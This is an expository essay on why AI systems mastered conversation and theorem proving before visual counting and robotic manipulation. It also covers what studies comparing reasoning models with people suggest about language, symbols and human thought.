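Before a language model can answer a question about a picture, another network has to convert the picture into vectors. This network, called an encoder, typically cuts the picture into square patches. A common size is 16 by 16 pixels, so with three colour values per pixel, each patch is a list of 768 numbers. The encoder turns patch $x_i$ into a vector

$$v_i = E x_i + p_i$$

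where $E$ is a grid of learned weights and $p_i$ marks the patch's position. A picture 1,024 pixels square gives 4,096 patches, and many systems shrink the picture or merge patches to save computation. The vectors pass through the encoder's layers, and the language model then receives the results much as it receives tokens of text. Details can get lost at any of these stages, and researchers have found evidence of trouble at several.

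Encoders lose some visual details. Many learn by matching pictures with captions, and captions rarely mention details like which way a dog is facing. In 2024 Shengbang Tong and colleagues searched for pairs of pictures that CLIP, a popular encoder of this kind, gave almost the same vector, but that an encoder trained on pictures alone could tell apart. They then wrote questions about the visible differences. People got 95.7% of the pairs right, while GPT-4V, then OpenAI's leading model for images, got 38.7%. A smaller model did better when it also received vectors from the other encoder, as we would expect if missing information was the problem.

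In other cases the image encoder captures the information, but the language model doesn't use it. Pooyan Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues gave four models from 2024 very simple tasks, such as saying whether two circles overlap or which letter in a word has a ring around it. The models averaged 58% accuracy, but came close to 100% when the shapes were well separated. The team then trained simple classifiers on the encoders' vectors and found that the vectors contained enough information to solve the tasks.

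A model may also answer from what it expects to see. In 2025 An Vo and colleagues altered familiar images, for example by adding a fourth stripe to the three-striped Adidas logo, and asked models to count. The models were right only 17% of the time on average, and mostly gave the number for the original image. Bayes' rule shows how this could happen. If a model assigns three stripes 1,000 times the probability of four, and unclear evidence from the picture favours four by 10 to 1, three is still 100 times as probable as four. The brain has the same problem in a dim hallway, but a person who doubts a first impression can walk up to the logo and count the stripes.

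Other errors look more human. In 2024 Declan Campbell and colleagues traced models' trouble with counting and visual search to the binding problem, the difficulty of keeping track of which features belong to which object. A system that is shown a red square and a green circle but registers only "red", "green", "square" and "circle" can't tell which shape is green. People also mix up features when they only glimpse a crowded display, but they can usually correct the mistake by attending to one object at a time.

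All these experiments used models from 2025 or earlier. Guo and colleagues tested some possible remedies on newer models. They ran four combinations of model and software that let the model work as an agent, for example by zooming in on parts of a picture. Claude Opus 5's score on 388 of the tasks rose from 30.8% to 51.3%. Across the four combinations, failures fell from 944 to 759.

The agents also did far more reasoning, so zooming may not explain all of the improvement. But errors about size fell from 137 to 105, while errors about depth, in which a model takes things that overlap in the picture to be lined up in space, barely changed, from 102 to 101. We would expect this pattern if closer inspection caused most of the improvement, because zooming in on a flat picture reveals small details but adds no information about depth. Similarly, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.9 points higher when given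 500 frames of a video instead of 10.

More reasoning without a closer look generally helped, but less dependably. When Guo and colleagues raised GPT-6 Astra's effort from "high" to the next setting, its score on questions about what had happened before the picture dropped from 64% to 50%. One proposed reason is that most current methods extend reasoning in text, even where language can't capture the visual structure clearly (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2026, *Toward Cognitive Supersensing in Multimodal Large Language Model*). To decide whether a sofa will fit through a door, for example, most people would picture it turning rather than describe the sofa and the door in sentences.

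Models can misread an image even after inspecting it at length. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) has 161 questions about scientific images, which models can inspect with tools. The best model, Gemini 4 Carbon, scored 64%. Claude Sonnet 5.5 used tools 3.6 times as often as GPT-6.1 Sol but scored about the same, 60% against 59%. These are different models, though, so Sonnet might have scored lower if it had used them less.

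### From seeing to acting

A robot needs much of what these tests measure, and it also has to control its own body. Its mistakes change the situation it has to deal with next. If it misjudges where a glass is, it may knock the glass over and then have to deal with a wet table instead of retrying the same task.

Robotics laboratories have trained robots directly on some household tasks. In April 2025 the San Francisco company Physical Intelligence described π0.5, a model that could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes where it had never trained. It put dishes in the sink and clothes in the laundry basket, though not always successfully. Its training included about 400 hours of data from mobile robots working in around 100 homes, along with much more data from other robots and the web. A child awake 12 hours a day gets 400 hours of experience in about five weeks.

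Later that year, the company trained a successor, π\*0.6, on its own attempts and human corrections as well as demonstrations. The robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours, folded laundry in a new home and assembled cardboard boxes in a factory. It succeeded more than 90% of the time on most of the tasks, and the new training roughly halved the failure rate on some of the hardest. These results are impressive, but a household would need a more reliable robot. One with a 90% chance of completing each of ten chores would complete all ten only about 35% of the time. The company also chose these tasks and trained the robot for them, so we can't tell from the results how it would handle a chore it had never practised.

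A shortage of data can't fully explain the slow progress in robotics. Physical Intelligence trained its first model, π0, on about 10,000 hours of robot data, or a little over two years of a child's waking time. In November 2025 another company, Generalist AI, reported training on 270,000 hours of recorded handling of objects, or about 62 years of waking time. If robots learned as much from an hour as children do, a few years' worth should have been plenty.

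The models that prove theorems can also control robots, with mixed results. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test in which language models operated a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. Each model got five practice rounds on each of ten tasks and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then attempted ten new scenes per task, with different rooms, lighting and layouts.

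GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts, and Claude Fable 5.2 in 43. Every model walked the robot to its goal in all the navigation trials, and most models usually played the full tune on a toy piano. Astra also got every sum right on an abacus and fitted every part onto a cart on a conveyor. But in 90 attempts across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack, and no model finished with any laundry in the washing machine.

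Any of these models could explain how to load a washing machine, so knowing what to do was hardly the problem. Piano keys and abacus beads move in only one way, so a model that has located them can work out how to press or push them. But a shirt changes shape every time the robot touches it, and the robot has to keep hold of a plate while sliding it into a narrow slot at the right angle. These differences probably explain much of the pattern, though Artificial Analysis didn't test them separately.

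The test doesn't rule out that a robot could load a dishwasher, because a language model with five practice rounds is a very different learner from a robot model trained on thousands of hours of handling objects. The test also doesn't show how any of these skills would carry over to a real kitchen.

The early success with walking fits the idea about automatic checking better than it fits Moravec's evolutionary explanation. In 2021 Nikita Rudin and colleagues trained a four-legged robot to walk on flat ground in under four minutes by running thousands of simulated copies at once on a graphics processor. Any copy that fell could start again immediately. The trained network then worked on a real robot.

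Engineers find it much harder to train robots in simulation to fold laundry. Simulated cloth doesn't behave quite like real cloth, so a robot that has learned to fold it may still fail with a real shirt. The robot can practise on real shirts instead, but each attempt takes minutes, and somebody has to crumple the shirt again before the next one.

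## What the order of difficulty says about human thought

Neural networks could write fluent conversation before they could add, and they proved theorems before they could reliably count the mugs in a picture or get a shirt into a washing machine. Whether we can learn anything about people from this order depends on what caused it. The order is a clue to how the brain works if evolution made some skills especially hard to copy, but it mostly reflects what people post online if the cause is that the internet contains more chat than long addition.

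### Four explanations of the order

Moravec and Erdil expected machines to master recent skills first, because evolution has had little time to perfect them in people. Or networks may first learn whatever people have recorded most. Narayanan's point about verifiers suggests that progress comes first where a program can check the answers. Rothschild (2024), in *Language and Thought*, gives a similar reason why backgammon, chess and Go were among the earliest successes of neural networks. A player chooses among a few moves, the position can be described compactly, and the result is clear. Networks may also learn a task sooner if few of its steps have to happen one after another.

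| | Arithmetic | Theorem proving | Conversation | Counting objects | Folding clothes | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What networks did** | Second | Third | First | Still unreliable | Still unreliable | |
| **Evolutionary age** | Early | Early | Middle | Late | Late | Conversation came before arithmetic |
| **Training data** | Middle | Late | Early | Late | Late | Theorem proving advanced with few human-written formal proofs |
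| **Automatic checking** | Early | Early | Late | Early | Late | Conversation came first, and counting lags |
| **Serial steps** | Middle | Late | Early | Middle | Middle | Very long proofs came before reliable counting |

The evolutionary explanation wrongly predicts that machines will find conversation harder than arithmetic. Talking is much older than written sums, yet GPT-3 wrote fluently before it could add long numbers. The explanation also makes no clear prediction about counting. Many animals can tell a larger group from a smaller one, but exact counting is a recent invention, so machines' trouble with counting mugs fits the explanation only if we treat it as a problem of seeing.

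A lack of training data explains GPT-3's trouble with sums quite well, since its training text contained very few of them. It explains difficulty with theorems less well, because AlphaProof made up for a shortage of formal proofs by practising with Lean, a program that checks proofs. If we count that practice as data, the explanation works again, but then the amount of data depends on whether a program can check the answers.

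Counting has been harder for models than the ease of checking answers automatically would suggest. A program that draws 14 mugs can label the picture with the correct count, so developers could generate unlimited counting exercises. Perhaps they haven't made enough of them, or practice on drawings doesn't carry over well to photographs. If the problem is only a lack of practice, models should learn to count long before they learn to fold laundry.

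The number of steps mattered most for the models of 2020, which had to answer at once. Letting models write out their working removed much of this limit, and also helps outside mathematics. *Reasoning aligns language models to human cognition* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) tested people and language models on gathering uncertain evidence and drawing conclusions from it, and found that extended reasoning was key to strong performance. But counting mugs takes only about one step per mug, while Claude and Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis runs to millions of lines of Lean.

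The explanations work better together. Pretraining gave models the skills that text covers thoroughly and need few steps per word, such as conversation. Writing out the steps then made longer calculations possible, and verifiable rewards improved whatever a program could check. Folding clothes had none of these advantages. This account is plausible, but a mixture of four explanations will fit almost any five tasks, especially ones people discuss because the results are surprising.

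If the order of difficulty is roughly right, it is better evidence about how engineers train networks than about brains. Evolution may still explain why a child can learn to fold a towel after a few demonstrations, but the evidence for that is how little practice the child needs, which would be the same if robots had learned to fold before they learned to chat. Networks' need to solve hard problems in serial steps is more likely to tell us something about people, because people also have to work through such problems bit by bit.

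### Response times and written reasoning

In 2025 Andrea de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues at MIT tested whether the problems that take people the longest also make reasoning models write the most. According to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*, they gave people and models the same problems from seven tasks, including arithmetic, intuitive reasoning and puzzles with coloured grids. They timed the people to the millisecond and counted the tokens each model wrote while working out its answer. A model's response time would have been a poor measure because it depends heavily on the hardware.

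*Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) compares the length of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, measured in tokens, with people's response times. Within a task, the correlation averaged 0.57, so reasoning length accounted for roughly a third of the variance in people's times. Across tasks, the correlation was 0.97, but this is less impressive than it looks because it compares only seven averages from very different tasks. Arithmetic took both people and models the least effort, and the grid puzzles took the most.

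We should expect some match of this kind from anything that solves problems step by step. A Tower of Hanoi with ten disks takes far more moves than one with three, so a person, a reasoning model and a simple program that printed every move would all take longer to solve it. We can therefore learn something about the problems from the match, but much less about whether people and models solve them in the same way.

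Several critics pressed this point. Dujmović noted that birds and cars both take longer to cover a longer distance, but don't share a mechanism. Vankov and colleagues found that changing a model's effort setting hardly affected its accuracy on five of six tasks, and that models wrote at length even about 2 + 2. De Varda's team replied that they were describing a regularity in behaviour and hadn't claimed that people and models use the same algorithm.

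Hu and Wang ran two OpenAI models on six of the tasks at low, medium and high effort. The correlation across tasks was about 0.89 at all three settings. But this was a weak test of whether effort matters, because the setting barely changed how much the models wrote when doing arithmetic and changed it only modestly on the other tasks.

Their closer look at arithmetic is more useful. People took longer over sums with a carry when the sums were written in digits, but not reliably when they were written in words. The larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, showed the same pattern, which is hard to explain by a general tendency to write more about longer questions. Hu and Wang also cite evidence that long reasoning doesn't produce the match by itself. Smaller models trained to imitate the written steps of reasoning models had an average correlation with human response times of only 0.34, compared with 0.64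 for the models they imitated.

*Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (Arthur, 2026) used a task whose difficulty has no obvious formal structure. In each of 160 problems, 120 people and several models had to choose the better explanation of two events. In one problem, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and later the performers have to make something seem like part of the act. The better explanation is that Alec's phone rang during the show.

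Longer problems take longer to read, so Arthur controlled for length. The correlations for seven reasoning models then ranged from 0.23 to 0.55. DeepSeek-V3, which isn't a reasoning model, had a correlation of 0.20. DeepSeek-R1 had 0.33, but the difference between the two could have been due to chance, so training for reasoning may not be essential to the match.

People and models also made similar mistakes. People were right on 82.5% of the problems that DeepSeek-R1 got right, but on only 47.8% of those it got wrong. Arthur takes the shared errors as a sign that the models were reasoning and not just remembering answers. But 47.8% is close to the 50% that people would have scored by guessing between two options. When people and models both reject the official answer, that answer may also be wrong.

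### When to give up

People and models also behave differently when they fail. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, reanalysed de Varda's data to compare successful and failed attempts at the same grid puzzle. People's successful attempts lasted about 27% longer than their failed ones, whereas the models wrote more when they failed. People typically made 16 changes to the grid in the quickest quarter of their failed attempts and 79 in the slowest quarter. Some people apparently gave up early, while others worked hard and still got the answer wrong.

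People and models differed in a similar way on intuitive reasoning problems. A third task, about relations between things, was less clear because the result for models depended on whether Wang analysed the models separately or together with people. The data included only one attempt by each model at each puzzle, so we don't know whether a model given the same puzzle many times would write more on the attempts that fail.

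If the finding holds up, broadly the same problems are hard for people and models, but the two stop working on them at different points. Different incentives might explain this. A volunteer who is stuck on a grid puzzle can finish the experiment sooner by guessing. A model doesn't get bored, and its developers may have rewarded only correct answers, in which case giving up would not have helped it.

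Some of the older similarities between human and machine reasoning came from language models without this training. In the Wason task, people have to choose which cards to turn over to test a rule. They do poorly with arbitrary rules, such as one linking vowels to even numbers, and better with realistic ones, such as a minimum drinking age. The published version of Dasgupta and Lampinen's work, *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*, reports that several models also did better with realistic rules. But *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models* found that human-like intuitive errors grew more common in successive models and then disappeared in ChatGPT, so a model can evidently lose human mistakes as it improves.

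### Learning logical rules

Psychologists have long used symbolic models to explain how people learn a rule from examples. One kind assumes that the mind has a language of thought, with elements such as "and", "or" and "not", and looks for a rule $h$ that accounts for the examples $D$:

$$P(h \mid D) \propto P(D \mid h)\,P(h)$$

The last term favours short rules. If each extra element halves the term, a rule with three fewer elements is eight times as probable as another that fits the examples equally well.

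Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025), in *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, compared a model of this kind with language models, using data from an experiment published in 2016. Participants had to work out what makes an object "wudsy". They saw up to five shapes at a time, picked the ones they thought were wudsy, and then learned the right answers. The 112 hidden rules ranged from simple ones such as "blue" to comparisons such as "the same shape as a yellow object". About 22 people worked through each list of some 75 objects. The language models got written descriptions instead, such as "medium blue rectangle".

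Loo and colleagues adjusted about 2% of the weights of Gemma, a Google model with 7 billion weights, to predict people's answers. On new lists of objects, Gemma accounted for 84.8% of the variance in people's answers, a significantly better fit than the symbolic model's, even though that model had also been fitted to human answers. When they trained Gemma on the correct answers instead, it became more accurate but accounted for only 57.6% of the variance, which implies that the version trained on people's answers had also matched their mistakes.

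The fit was just as good on 20 rules that the team left out of training, but those rules had the same logical parts as the others. Training made almost no difference on two rules about majorities and minorities, which were unlike any of the training rules. Gemma also never learned "same colour as another object", which people and the symbolic model both learned. And a network with billions of weights can fit human data in many more ways than a symbolic model with a few adjustable settings, so a better fit alone doesn't make it a better explanation.

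The team also asked GPT-4 to state the rules it was using. Its answers agreed with its stated rule about 96% of the time, but the rules were often long-winded. For "circle or blue, but not both", it gave a rule about large green or medium yellow circles, which fitted only 71% of the examples. When the right rule needed only "and", "or", "not" and similar elements, GPT-4 found that rule or an exact equivalent 44% of the time, compared with 82% for the symbolic model. People may also pile up special cases when they can't find a neat rule, but the participants described their rules too vaguely to tell.

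### What symbols still explain

In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks were poor models of thought because they weren't systematic enough. Anyone who understands "dogs chase cats" also understands "cats chase dogs". A system that combines symbols has this ability automatically, since the symbols for "dogs" and "cats" can go in either position, whereas a network might learn one sentence and not the other.

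Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, reply that networks now show abilities that researchers used as evidence for symbols in human thought. Networks can combine familiar ideas in new ways, produce new sentences and learn from a few examples. About 67% of the sentences that GPT-2 generated had a grammatical structure that did not appear in its training text. Networks still make unsystematic errors, as people do.

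They conclude that such behaviour no longer shows that people think by manipulating symbols. In Marr's terms, symbols may still be the right description at the computational level, while the process at the algorithmic level is more like a neural network. For example, logic can specify which arguments are valid, and so what a good reasoner should aim for, even if the reasoner's brain contains no symbol for "not".

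The rule-learning results fit this division of labour. The symbolic model was better at finding the right rule, and Gemma was better at predicting people's responses as they learned. But Loo and colleagues couldn't tell whether Gemma differed from the symbolic model in its basic concepts, in how it searched for rules, or in both. Gemma's weights might even implement something like symbols.

Griffiths and colleagues acknowledge that networks show these abilities only after training on material from symbolic systems, such as language, computer code and mathematics. Networks trained on roughly what a child sees and hears don't yet have strong symbolic abilities. Children get help from symbols too, especially at school, but people invented algebra and logic without textbooks to learn them from. Until a network does something similar, we can't rule out that people start with some capacity for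 symbols that networks get from their training data.

### Language and thought in the brain

Research on the brain suggests that people do not reason in language, even if language models reason well. In 2016 Marie Amalric and Stanislas Dehaene scanned 15 professional mathematicians and 15 equally qualified academics from other fields while they judged whether spoken statements were true, false or meaningless. In the mathematicians, statements about algebra, analysis, geometry and topology all activated a network of areas that also responds to simple numbers. This network had little overlap with the areas that process sentences.

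Brain scans show which areas are active during a task, but not whether the task requires them. Researchers can test this by studying people with aphasia, a loss of language through brain damage. In 2005 Rosemary Varley and colleagues described three patients with severe aphasia who couldn't reliably tell who did what to whom in a sentence like "The dog chased the cat". They could still do calculations with brackets and subtractions where order matters, such as 12 − 5 and 5 − 12. Arthur cites newer work with aphasic patients suggesting that logical reasoning doesn't depend on language either.

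These findings are strong evidence that adults can reason without using their language system. They don't show that people could have learned to reason this way without language. The mathematicians had spent years listening to lectures and reading proofs, and the patients had learned arithmetic before they lost their language.

In 2024 Kyle Mahowald, Anna Ivanova and colleagues applied the distinction to language models, separating formal linguistic competence (knowing the rules and patterns of a language) from functional competence (using language to do things in the world). *Dancing with Deer* (2025) lists logical and mathematical reasoning, social understanding and planning as examples of functional competence. The names are confusing, because proving a theorem is formal reasoning but belongs to functional competence. Mahowald and colleagues found that language models were very good at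 grammar but unreliable at functional tasks.

### Does the distinction survive?

This distinction no longer describes what language models can't do. Fedorenko, who worked on it with Mahowald and Ivanova, told MIT News that before reasoning models appeared, she had expected networks that could reason to be "a long ways off", even though networks were already good at perception and language.

The distinction between formal and functional competence better describes how models acquire the two abilities. Models learned to write grammatically just from being trained to continue text. Mahowald and colleagues wrote that functional competence often required special training or outside tools. Reasoning models got their skill at mathematics largely from extra training with verifiable rewards, and AlphaProof relied on the proof checker Lean.

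There is also some evidence that models handle linguistic form separately from other abilities. *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) tested a model at successive points in its training. Its vectors became better at predicting activity on the left side of the brain, where most people process language, than on the right. This happened between about 5 and 13 billion training tokens, just as the model began to write well-formed prose, and was unrelated to its scores on school mathematics or common sense. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) cites other evidence that models don't always use the same internal representations for linguistic form and for broader tasks.

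Even if a model keeps grammar and reasoning apart, it may handle each differently from a person. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) argues that models process even grammar very differently from people, and that they draw inferences by powerful pattern recognition rather than deeper reasoning. The claim about grammar is compatible with the evidence on reading times. The claim about inference is harder to assess, because a model that finds a proof accepted by Lean has reasoned in at least one important sense, whatever process it used.

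Reasoning models write their steps in words, but this doesn't show that they think in words. De Varda told MIT News that the steps often contain errors or nonsense even when the answer is right, and he suspects that the real computation happens in a more abstract form. Arthur mentions experiments in which meaningless filler tokens helped models as much as written steps did on some tasks, and others in which networks reasoned without writing anything. So models may be more like the mathematicians Amalric and Dehaene studied than their written reasoning suggests.

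### Rothschild's case for language

The philosopher Daniel Rothschild nevertheless thinks that language does a great deal for thought, and bases his argument on which AI systems have succeeded:

1. Only AI systems with extensive language training can reason well across many subjects.
2. The best explanation is that language makes such reasoning much easier to compute.
3. So language may do the same for people.

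The first step is about breadth. A network can excel at Go or face recognition without any text, but it remains a specialist. A language model can combine facts about tables, toilet rolls and gravity to predict that a roll on an uneven table may end up on the floor. Rothschild says he would be wrong if a system with no language training could continue videos in ways that showed a good grasp of causes, people's goals and numbers, or if it could learn new games as quickly as people do. In May 2026 he added that reasoning models support his conclusions.

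His explanation is that language leaves out most of what doesn't matter. Telling someone that their bicycle has been stolen takes about 200 bits of text. A 15-second video of the theft, at the quality of a modest video call, takes about 12 million. The video also shows the thief's shoes and the colour of the sky, and a network that learns from it has to learn which details matter. This could also help explain why robots have learned so slowly from hundreds of thousands of hours of recordings, and why models seem to have less trouble with common sense in words than in pictures.

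But text has another advantage over video because its writers have already done much of the thinking. A book about bicycles includes the reason thieves prefer some locks to others, while a recording of a bicycle rack doesn't. Language models could therefore succeed more because of what people have written down than because of language as a format. Rothschild partly accepts this, saying that models benefit from large amounts of information in language and not from grammar alone. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need text that describes scenes in the same compact way but contains none of the writers' conclusions.

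Fedorenko, Steven Piantadosi and Edward Gibson argued in 2024 that language is mainly a tool for communication and reflects the sophistication of human thought rather than producing it. Rothschild's view is compatible with much of their evidence, because he claims only that language makes some kinds of thinking easier. Language could also help people acquire an ability that they can later use without it, as the patients with aphasia did with arithmetic.

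Number is the best example. Rothschild cites research suggesting that people need a system of symbols to understand exact quantities above about three. In 2011 Elizabet Spaepen and colleagues studied deaf adults in Nicaragua who had never learned a conventional language and communicated with their own gestures. The adults had jobs and used money, but when they had to match the number of objects in a group larger than three, their answers were often close rather than exact.
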